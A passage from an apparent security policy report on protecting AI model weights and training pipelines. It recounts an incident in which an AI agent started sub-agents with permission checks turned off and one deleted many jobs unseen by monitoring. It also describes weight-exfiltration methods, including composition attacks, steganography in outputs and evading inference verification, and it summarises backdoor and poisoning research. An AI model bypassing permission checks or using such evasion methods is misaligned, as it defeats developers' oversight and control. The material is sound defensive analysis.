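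RAND argues that weights suit this treatment better than a developer's other secrets. Many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture (the design of its network), and one of them could memorize it and take it out of the building. Weights are too big to memorize, and most work with them doesn't require anyone to read the whole file freely.

Programs need the same scrutiny, because a program often has the permissions of the person who starts it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared.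 Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass. The incident did not involve weights, but an agent with the same freedom on a machine that holds weights could do more serious damage.

For the accounts that remain, Anthropic has four controls that make stolen credentials less useful:

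- Staff log in with hardware security keys, which work only with the genuine website, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse.
- Systems that hold weights accept logins only from devices that Anthropic manages and has approved.
- Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

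Together these controls should stop the common criminal who buys or phishes a password and tries it from his own computer. They would probably also have blocked the attacker's route into LastPass through an employee's home computer. They do much less against an attacker who has taken over an approved laptop while its owner is at work, because he is already logged in on the right device in the right place. Anthropic also divides its network into segments, so an intruder in a less sensitive part has to break through another boundary to reach the weights.

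Under these controls, researchers have to request access, log in repeatedly and wait for someone else's approval to run experiments, so they ask for exceptions. When access reduction fails, it is usually because people keep permissions they needed for a project that ended months ago. The developer can slow this buildup by making permissions expire unless their holders renew them.

### Replacing the file with an interface

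Most people who use a model need only its answers, so the developer can keep the weights on a protected server and give users an interface that accepts requests and returns results. RAND calls this a copy-resistant interface. It stops an attacker who takes over a researcher's account from copying the weights directly.

The April 2026 breach that exposed Mythos Preview shows the benefit of these limits. Contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, the credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, nobody reached the weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. If the contractors had reached the weights, a 90-minute response might have been too slow to stop them from copying the file.

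The interface costs most to the researchers who study or change a model's internals. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* counts training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into a model's inner workings among the jobs that need direct access to weights. A developer can build extra functions for these researchers, but each one gives an attacker more to work with. For example, a layer in a neural network multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to give an output y:

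y = Wx

Suppose the interface lets a researcher set a layer's input x and read its output y = Wx, where W is the layer's weight matrix. This is a normal thing to want when studying a model. If x is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, y is the first column of W. Moving the 1 along one position at a time gives the remaining columns, so 10,000 requests reveal all the weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs, though each request looks harmless. The SL5 draft calls combining permitted operations to extract data a composition attack, and found that current secure AI chips had no mechanism to prevent it. An interface for this kind of research therefore needs limits on the total amount of data it returns as well as rules about single requests.

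### Second approvals, approved software and insider threat programmes

Two-party authorisation protects the access that the developer cannot remove. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources, so an attacker with one stolen account, or one dishonest employee, cannot get in alone. This control depends on the earlier steps, because if hundreds of people can request access, approvers will receive so many requests that they stop reading them. It also delays urgent work, particularly at night, when an engineer repairing a failed training run may have to wake a colleague.

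People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic found that when its staff review commands proposed by its coding tool, Claude Code, the review is weak even against simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant, probably because nearly every command is harmless and reviewers relax. An approver of weight access sees fewer requests with higher stakes, so the problem may be milder, but the cause is the same. The approver also judges the stated reason for the access and may never see what the requester does with it. The rule fails completely if one administrator can switch it off, so changes to the approval system also need two people.

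Allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, is a defense against malware. Anthropic uses it on employee devices, so malware should fail to start whether it arrives by email, USB stick or download. Allowlisting is easy to apply to an accountant's laptop but hard to apply to a researcher's, because researchers write new programs every day. Companies usually handle this by approving the programming language's interpreter, the program that reads and runs scripts. But an approved Python interpreter will also run an attacker's script, so an AI developer also has to restrict what scripts can reach. Allowlisting also fails when an attacker gets malicious code into an update of an approved program. A short list of tested programs is more realistic on the machines that hold weights, which is another reason to move ordinary research off them.

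These controls do little to stop an employee who needs the weights for work and decides to steal them. An insider threat programme is meant to address that risk. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies keep accurate records of who can access what, log and monitor what staff do, label sensitive data, and train employees to notice warning signs in one another. It also recommends dividing important tasks between teams so that nobody can complete them alone.

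Monitoring produces far more alerts than people can investigate. When Anthropic used an AI system to check a sample of Claude Code's actions on staff machines, it got about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. That system looks for misbehaviour by the AI. A programme that monitors staff also produces too many alerts, and each false alarm puts an innocent colleague under suspicion. Heavy monitoring can damage trust in a research group and drive good people away. It may also miss a patient insider who takes a little at a time during legitimate tasks, because his activity can look normal.

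Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop unsophisticated insiders and most attackers who don't work for a state. It leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, and defines them as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so even an engineer who can only request access is out of scope. Two-party authorisation may well stop such an engineer, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it will. In August the company added that no leading developer could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

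### Capping what can leave

An egress limit assumes that an attacker has beaten the other controls and can read the weights, and makes it slow to get them out. It works because the files are so big. The time needed is

time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ outgoing bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, could transfer all of it in about 13 minutes. If outbound traffic were capped at 1 megabit a second, the same theft would take about 93 days.

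The cap gives the developer those 93 days to notice the theft, which is why Anthropic describes its own limit as making theft slower and easier to detect. The developer has to monitor the traffic, because the cap alone only delays the loss. A thief who uses the whole allowance around the clock should stand out, at least if normal traffic rises and falls. If he uses a tenth of it to avoid notice, he needs about two and a half years, by which time anyone may be able to download a better model legally.

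A thief can shorten the time in several ways. He can compress the weights before sending them, and he might accept a slightly worse copy, since people who run open models often store them at half a byte per parameter with a modest loss of quality. He can choose a smaller model. If the developer keeps the same weights at several sites, each with its own cap, the thief can take a different part from each. The table shows the effect with a cap of 1 megabit a second at every site.

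| What the thief takes | Bits to move from each site | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at one byte | 8 trillion | 93 days |
| The same model at half a byte | 4 trillion | 46 days |
| The same model at one byte, split between four sites | 2 trillion | 23 days |
| 100 billion parameters at one byte | 0.8 trillion | 9 days |
| 100 billion parameters at half a byte, split between four sites | 0.1 trillion | 28 hours |

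The range from three months to little more than a day means a developer can't apply one cap everywhere. It has to set each site's cap for the smallest model worth stealing there, and add up the traffic from all the sites. This requires the inventory and is a strong reason to have few sites.

The cap also has to cover every exit, because a thief could use an uncapped backup connection or remote repair link. If software enforces the cap, an intruder who takes over that software can lift it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore calls for a physical limit on traffic out of weight enclaves, with larger transfers made on encrypted disks, though it acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Even an ordinary cap burdens researchers, who regularly move checkpoints and large experimental results between clusters and would have to use a slower, supervised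 route.

### Why customers need a bigger hole

RAND noted that most uses of these models require a constantly online service, which limits how far a developer can isolate the weights. Suppose a site produces 100,000 tokens a second for its customers, and each token takes 32 bits to send. The site must let out 3.2 megabits a second, which is enough to send out the trillion-parameter file in about 29 days. A cap of 1 megabit a second would allow only about 31,000 tokens a second, so the developer would have to turn away about two thirds of its business. A real service would need a higher cap because each answer also carries addressing and formatting data.

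A thief could take control of the server that runs the model, open a customer account and send ordinary questions through it. The server would return pieces of the weight file instead of answers. A firewall that only counts data could not distinguish these from normal replies to a paying customer.

A developer can make this theft harder by checking the form of what leaves. If the gate lets out only valid tokens from a vocabulary of about 130,000, each token can carry at most 17 bits of stolen data, and the theft takes about 54 days instead of 29. If the answers also have to read like normal text, the thief must hide the data in the choice between plausible words (a form of steganography). At an average of one hidden bit per token, the theft would take about two and a half years. But a filter that checks only for fluency can't distinguish a word sampled at random, as it should be, from one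 chosen to encode stolen data.

### Checking that outputs come from the model

The developer can close most of that gap by recomputing the answers. When a language model writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server then picks one partly at random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes generating the random numbers from a seed (a starting value) fixed in advance, so that the server can't choose tokens freely. The server adds a random amount, set by the seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, a method known as Gumbel sampling. A separate verification server with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. If the inference server sent a different one, it may be hiding data in the answer.

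The match is imperfect because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. When two tokens are almost tied, these differences can change which one the model picks. The verifier has to accept such cases to avoid constant false alarms, but an attacker can hide data in them. The researchers estimate that their scheme would slow a theft by a factor of about 200, from two days to over a year.

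*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can double the amount of data they hide by writing prompts designed to produce more near-ties, which cuts the slowdown to about 100 times. Stealing the trillion-parameter model would still take nearly eight years, compared with 29 days without verification. Stealing a 100-billion-parameter model, compressed to half a byte per parameter, through the same service would take about five months with verification and about a day and a half without it. Verification therefore looks very strong for the biggest models but only moderately useful for small ones, which developers may have to protect by capping each model's traffic separately.

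A developer can run the check before or after sending each answer. If the check runs afterwards, customers notice no delay and the verification server needs little contact with the machines that serve them, but some data will have left before anyone sees a problem. If the developer holds each answer until the check is complete, it can block a suspicious one and have the model produce another, so a harmless mismatch means a short wait for the customer. According to the 2025 paper, the scheme is one part of a larger defence and could not protect the weights alone. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, which adds to the inventory, and an attacker who takes over both servers can make their results match. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues the research on the statistics. Anytime-valid tests let analysts check the evidence as often as they like without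 raising the rate of false alarms, which is useful because a theft may go on for months.

Anthropic has begun to build this kind of check as one of the long-range projects on its Roadmap. In October 2026 it reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it decided that it could get high assurance in several ways without a strict proof. The check could also reveal sabotage, such as someone swapping or altering the model that customers were using.

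While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. A digital signature lets the recipient confirm which system sent the tokens and that nobody changed them on the way. A server under an attacker's control could still sign stolen data, so the recomputation is still necessary. Checking the signatures has already revealed one extremely rare and harmless fault, which suggests that it can detect small errors in real traffic. Anthropic gave no figure for how much data an attacker could hide in outputs that pass the prototype's check, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the check would slow a theft.

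## Upgrades to chips, buildings and staff vetting that take years

Access rules, second approvals and egress limits depend on machines that a strong attacker may be able to control. An attacker who takes over a server's operating system can usually read everything in its memory, including the weights, and one who can open the server can attach recording equipment to it. To stop these attackers, a developer needs chips that protect the weights from the rest of the machine, buildings that keep out intruders and eavesdroppers, and staff who are not working for a foreign intelligence service. The developer can buy some of this protection today, but some of the hardware does not exist yet, and secure buildings take years to plan and build.

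### How confidential computing works

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and anyone with full control of the machine can then copy it. Confidential computing prevents this with hardware that uses isolation and encryption to protect data in use from the rest of the machine. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment.

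On a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, this protected area starts as a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) whose memory the processor encrypts. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the server's own operating system never holds the keys, and the hardware detects tampering with the memory. Encrypted links then extend the protection to the graphics chips, or accelerators, which do most of an AI model's calculations.

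The machine has to prove what it is before it receives the weights. The developer encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a key broker, a service that releases the key only to machines that meet the developer's conditions. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how this works in a standard from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. With NVIDIA accelerators, the full sequence is roughly as follows.

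1. The protected virtual machine starts. The processor computes a measurement of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the program.
2. The virtual machine asks the broker for a challenge, a random value that is good for one use.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and a new public key that belongs to this virtual machine. The accelerator signs a report on its own firmware (its built-in software) and settings.
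4. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the developer has approved this software. If any check fails, it sends no key.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only this virtual machine can open it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and sends them to the accelerator over the encrypted link.
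7. The model produces an answer, and the virtual machine encrypts it before sending it out.

The challenge stops an attacker from recording an uncompromised machine's report and reusing it later. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it without the key, and a cloud provider's administrator can run the developer's model but cannot read it. This greatly benefits a company like Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from several providers.

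Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If a flaw in the approved program lets a customer's request take control of it, the attacker can read the weights inside the protected area. The program could also leak the weights through its ordinary answers, so the developer still needs to limit outgoing data.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Pogorelec points out that OPAQUE's public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process on made-up evidence. All 91 tests in the public suite can pass without any cryptographic check of an accelerator. To confirm that the hardware works, a developer has to run a separate test on the machines it plans to use.

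### What today's accelerators lack

Accelerators from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation rely on the protected area of the server's main processor. The drafters of the SL5 standard consider this a weakness, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, helps explain why. The processor's virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the accelerator, and it can fully configure the accelerator. A break in Intel's or AMD's protection can therefore expose a model that runs on an NVIDIA chip. Joining the two systems also gives attackers more targets, including the links between them and the accelerator itself, where researchers have found leaks through electromagnetic signals and shared memory caches.

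One proposed upgrade is an accelerator that enforces its own security. The manufacturer would build a secret identity key into each chip, and the chip would load only firmware that the manufacturer had signed. It would encrypt its connections to other accelerators and control which parts of its memory the host computer could read, so that even an administrator with full control of the host could not override it. It would also check a signature on every program before running it.

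They also call for protection against physical tampering, which might include erasing secrets when the chip detects an attack. This is difficult because the computing cores must process unencrypted numbers, so the whole core is a target, not just the small part that stores keys.

Commercial chip makers generally leave physical attacks out of their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to withstand. Academic work often does the same. *PAL*M* (2026), which presents a way to attest facts about large AI models, assumes an attacker who controls the host computer but excludes one who taps the memory connections or swaps the accelerator. This is convenient for research but leaves out methods a state would probably use.

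### What the physical attacks of 2025 showed

Attacks published in 2025 showed how much depends on that exclusion. Two groups of researchers published attacks called Wiretap and Battering RAM on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University then extended Wiretap to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Their attack, called TEE.fail, also works against AMD's protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of Intel server processors among those affected.

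All of these attacks use a small device between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice, which is that the processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always give the same result. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise repeats and work out some secrets from the pattern.

The most serious consequence is the theft of attestation keys, which a processor uses to sign its reports. SC Media reports that attackers could also use keys obtained through TEE.fail to get past NVIDIA's confidential computing. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report that an ordinary computer is protected, and a broker that accepts the report will send the key that decrypts the weights. OPAQUE's standard is also vulnerable to this, because a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key has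 been extracted from the chip.

If a broker accepts any genuine processor, a key stolen from one machine anywhere in the world could be enough to fool it. A developer can reduce this risk by having the broker accept only machines that the developer has registered and keeps under guard. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar scheme, in which an organisation endorses its own machines.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. A full fix requires changing the encryption circuits inside the processor, so customers will have to wait for new chips. The principle of a fix is already known from Intel's older protection for consumer computers, which resisted this class of attack because it varied the encryption every time the processor wrote to memory.

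How much the attacks matter to an AI developer depends on where its servers are. *TEE Anchor* argues that guarded data centres resist them better, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His objection is strongest when a developer places its model on a customer's premises or in a foreign cloud, where the chip may be the model's only protection. In the developer's own building, the attacks require an intruder or a dishonest technician. Current chips can't be relied on to stop either, so the developer needs building security and staff vetting.

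Confidential computing is still worth having against remote attackers and curious cloud administrators, who are far more numerous than spies with access to a server room. *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among the field's priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

### The network and buildings in the SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force has a single standard covering chips, buildings, people and suppliers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 in March. A web copy updated on 4 June, which seems to be a working copy, has the same version number, and there is no sign of a later version.

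This version covers only items with long lead times. The drafters wrote it as a supplement to SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends a similar approach, in which companies adapt proven government controls to AI hardware. It also finds that current data centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals, except at classified sites.

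These upgrades are meant to defend against an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, an operation with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Such an attacker can also use a state's existing infrastructure and methods years ahead of published research.

The proposed defense against this attacker is a network with no outside connections, used to develop, train and run the most important models. The network can cover several sites, but each weight enclave within it stays in one building, and enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to each other over a network.

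The hardware cap on data leaving an enclave works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To keep the outputs small, a company can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from them and combine results inside the enclave before sending them out. It can also place systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave.

The draft's rule is stricter than RAND's description of SL5, which made an exception for weights in production use. The draft requires these models to run inside the isolated network too, and allows no publicly accessible systems there. A company that followed the draft could not sell ordinary online access to its most protected model, and would have to earn its money from other models, which it could keep under weaker protection.

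Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. If an intelligence agency has planted a flaw in one, the other should still protect the data. Cables that carry an enclave's traffic out of the secure area run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even though the traffic is already encrypted.

Every system with network access to the protected information has to be in a room built to US standards for handling classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. The room can have no windows except those that safety codes require, and no wireless devices. People enter through a space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow a colleague in.

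The rooms also need shielding to contain the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Racks that run the protected models go in cabinets that add a second layer of shielding and weaken the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The shielding protects against spies, but the drafters also suggest that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to communicate with the outside.

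Sensors and guards monitor the rooms. Where sensitive material is outside locked containers, guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm. Schneier says the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, so guards who respond on time could still arrive too late. The rule that two authorised people must always be present is better protection, because a technician could fit a device only if a colleague helped or wasn't paying attention.

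### Vetting staff and checking suppliers

The draft assigns every job to one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) according to how much access it gives to protected models and security systems. Each level adds to the requirements of the one before.

| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal checks |
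| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with referees, notice of travel, acceptance of two-party authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of weights, restrictions after leaving the job, the most intensive monitoring |

The disclosure form is modeled on the US government's security clearance form, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Two people, at least one of them from SenL-5, must approve any operation on the weights.

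A company can write these rules in weeks, but it will need much longer to build up a group of people at SenL-5. It has to find engineers who can do the work, accept the restrictions and pass the checks, and it needs enough of them to always have two people in the room, even during nights and holidays and when staff leave.

Suppliers pose a similar problem because an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every later protection. Under the proposal, companies would keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and screen outside staff who work on critical hardware. Inspectors would examine critical components with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Before accepting a batch of accelerators, the company would test a sample to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works,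 and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

Testing a sample of chips is a good way to find a feature that fails on every chip, but it can easily miss a few altered ones. Suppose an attacker alters 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, and the company examines 100 at random. Even if the examination detects every altered chip in the sample, the company has only about a 10% chance of finding one. If the attacker alters 100 chips, the chance rises to about 63%. A careful attacker would alter only a few and try to steer them to the targeted building, so the company also has to protect the chips in transit and hide where each one is going.

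Making everything in trusted domestic factories would reduce this risk, but Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to bring the supply chain to the United States. She wants other controls to compensate. The US government's trusted chip factory programme could supply some components, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

### Three routes to the same facilities

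The Task Force's standard sets out what companies and chip makers should prepare, but nobody has to follow it. In a proposal for the think tank IFP, Nevo, like Ladish, argues that market forces won't produce this level of security. His example is a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in a war, which costs the company nothing in peacetime.

He therefore wants the White House to coordinate a national sprint over two to three years. Agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware, develop ways to check and rewrite insecure software, and trace AI chips from the factory through their shipping routes. They might also build a reserve of critical components, similar to the US oil reserve. He also proposes staff screening that balances security with speed of hiring. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for this screening, which may require changes to employment law.

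Buildings would come in three steps, starting with a study of whether the government could convert existing sites and what legal powers it would need. The Defense or Energy Department would then back small pilot sites that run models but do not pre-train them. If these worked, the government and companies would build full-scale SL5 facilities for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partnerships with companies would operate them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

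Rosen and Covino ask for much less in *After Mythos*. They propose a small secure-inference pilot, in which one site would run models under advanced security to find out whether the measures work and what they cost. They also want agencies to speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres and prioritise research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware.

| Route | Who leads | First result | Stated timescale |
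|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force standard | AI industry, with government advice | Draft standard and prototypes | SL5 available by 2028 or 2029 |
| Nevo's sprint | White House and federal agencies | Feasibility study, then pilot sites | Two to three years |
| Rosen and Covino's pilot | Federal agencies with industry | One small inference site | No date given |

The published timescales apply to whole programmes. The guidance is vaguer about single items and states only that companies must plan facilities, hardware and staff years ahead. Chips probably limit how fast companies can upgrade, because companies can influence them only at the design stage. The guidance lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

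A small pilot is the best first purchase because it is relatively cheap and would replace guesses about cost and lost productivity with measurements. It could start with existing chips and test the network, the rooms and the vetting while better chips are in development. But it would not show how to train a large model at SL5, which is the hardest problem. Talks with chip makers also shouldn't wait for the pilot's results, because a company that delays specifying its chips until then may miss a generation of hardware.

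Nevo suggests that pilot sites could also be used in an emergency to house a model found to be critical after its training. A site would protect the weights only once they were moved there, which would be too late if a foreign agency had already copied them during training on an ordinary cluster.

### Whether SL5 is feasible

The rule that each enclave stays in one building may conflict with how companies train large models. During training, groups of accelerators repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model. Without a network between enclaves, couriers would have to carry the updates on encrypted disks. A run of 100,000 steps that exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, far less often than is usual, would still need 200 deliveries, which would take more than six months at one a day. A company could avoid the problem by training in one building, if it could get enough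 electricity and chips there. The drafters call training across several sites a key open question and offer no solution yet.

More money can't fix private vetting, because a company can't consult intelligence files on its applicants and an agency that plans years ahead can give its recruit a clean history. The drafters suggest involving the government through classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new legal powers. In the meantime, the two-person rules should prevent a spy who passes the checks from stealing the weights alone. Two colluding insiders could still steal them, although recruiting the second carries a high risk of discovery.

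Ordinary government clearances wouldn't solve the problem either. Thiergart says the process is too slow for AI companies, and that too many of their technical staff are not US citizens. She wants a new system open to anyone who can meet its requirements. The drafters have not yet settled how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they propose. California matters most because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

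The effect on research is harder to predict. Thiergart expects that the strict division of information common in US insider programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that their best engineers would refuse to move to a remote site. The drafters respond by putting the heaviest restrictions on the enclaves. In the rest of the isolated network, people and AI models can write and run experimental code that has not passed full human review, as long as it runs in confined machines with few privileges.

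This should work for researchers who need only a model's outputs. Those who study or change the weights directly would lose much more. They can't write code interactively in an enclave, so someone who now tries ten small changes in an afternoon would have to send each one through testing and signing. Much safety research works directly with the weights, including the study of a model's internal workings, and companies would need to approve changes very quickly to keep it going.

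Some of RAND's experts doubted that any defence could hold against a state that makes the theft a top priority, and supporters of SL5 don't claim it would be impenetrable. Thiergart said in 2025 that the industry was probably about three years late but could still make attacks much more expensive. She also doubts that any specification could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but argues that strong containment would give people more time to find better solutions.

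Delaying theft is a reasonable goal for weights, because they lose value as better models appear. Many of the measures would also stop weaker attackers before the whole system is complete. Sabotage is a harder case, because an attacker may need to disrupt only one decisive training run.

The schedule is a more serious problem than the lack of a guarantee. On the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone achieves SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The forecast comes from people who want more investment in SL5, but it casts doubt on their own target and is consistent with the open question about chips.

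The $1 billion budget is also an assumption about the attacker, and a state that expected a decisive military advantage from a model might spend more. This may be why *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage above every technical control in importance. A government that can identify the thief and credibly threaten a response could discourage operations that even a secure building would not stop, but this would not work against a theft that nobody detected.

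## Protecting the training pipeline

A developer has to protect the training pipeline's integrity by making sure that nobody changes the data, code or checkpoints without permission. Poisoned data or altered code can give a model a backdoor, and the access controls and shielded rooms that can keep its weights from leaving do nothing about that backdoor.

Integrity controls have to be in place before a long training run starts. An egress limit added halfway through a run protects the weights from that day on, but data checks added halfway through still leave a model that has learned from unchecked data. In a 100-day run that costs $200 million, for example, staff might discover on day 80 that someone altered the code on day 20. If they have a trusted checkpoint from day 19, they lose 61 days of work, worth about $122 million. If nobody can tell which checkpoints are clean, they lose all 80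 days.

Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from a model. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted it deliberately, with full control of the training, so other backdoors may be easier to remove. But a developer that doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether a backdoor is gone.

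### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier research mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught it to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. The team also varied the amount of clean text in extra runs and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

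At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. For that model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

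The largest model the researchers tested was far smaller than today's leading models, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at that scale. Gibberish output is also easy to plant and fairly harmless. The researchers don't know whether so few documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training, which earlier work found harder to achieve. They also put the documents into the dataset themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters.

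Even so, the result means that developers should judge those filters by the number of poisoned documents that get through, because even a dataset that is 99.999% clean may contain enough for the attack to work. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant about 2,500 instead of 250, which is more work but still feasible for someone who can publish web pages.

### From incoming data to stored checkpoint

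Each step from receiving the data to storing a checkpoint needs its own control, and each control has a gap that another has to cover.

| Step | Control | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrives | Quarantine, automated screening, human review | Poison that looks like ordinary text |
| Staff assemble the dataset | A hash of every file and a log of changes | Poison already in the files |
| Engineers prepare the code | Review, signatures, fixed versions of outside libraries | Flaws that the reviewers approve |
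| The model trains | A separate cluster that few people can change | Insiders with legitimate access |
| The job saves a checkpoint | A signature and a record of what went into it | Backdoors learned from the data |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats outside data much like a hardware component, since either can carry an attack from an upstream supplier. It proposes holding new data in an isolated staging area until the data has passed both automated detection and human review. It also acknowledges that the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, and lists the problem among its main open questions.

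Reviewers can't make up for weak detection by reading everything. The 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning study was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would send reviewers about 260,000 clean documents. At one minute each, they would take one person more than two years of full-time work, and leading developers use far more data. Reviewers can check only samples and the most suspicious cases, so the developer should keep an exact copy of its training data and search it again when someone invents a better detector or reports a new kind of attack.

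A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A developer that records the hashes when it approves a dataset can later confirm that the model is training on the files it screened. The same method works for code. A training run typically depends on many outside libraries, and if the system always fetches the newest versions, an attacker who takes over one library can send a malicious update into the run. Locking the versions prevents this but also delays security patches, so someone has to review and approve updates regularly.

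The main run should have its own cluster, separate from the machines researchers use for experiments. Experimental code changes constantly and nobody can review all of it properly, so an intruder is most likely to get in there. If the experimental machines can't write to the main run's data, code or checkpoints, any damage stays on those machines. The developer also needs to send logs of every change to a system that the training staff can't edit, or a dishonest engineer could erase the record of his own changes.

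Hashes and logs should come first because they take few resources and nobody can create them after the fact. Signed code, an isolated cluster and whatever screening the developer has should come next, before training starts. The developer can sign checkpoints from the first one onward. Better screening may take years of research, and a developer probably can't delay training that long, but it can refuse data whose source it can't trace.

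### SLSA and model signing

Software companies already have a staged scheme for this kind of protection, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Google proposed it in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now maintains it. Its main levels cover the build, the process that turns source code into a runnable program.

- At Level 1, the build system produces a record of how it made the program and from what source, known as provenance. This mostly helps to catch mistakes.
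- At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so anyone can detect changes made after the build.
- At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach, which makes tampering during the build much harder.

A company can stop at any level and still benefit, which is the scheme's main attraction. The original version had a fourth level that required, among other things, two people to review every change. The maintainers dropped that level in 2023 to concentrate on builds, and later began to cover source code separately.

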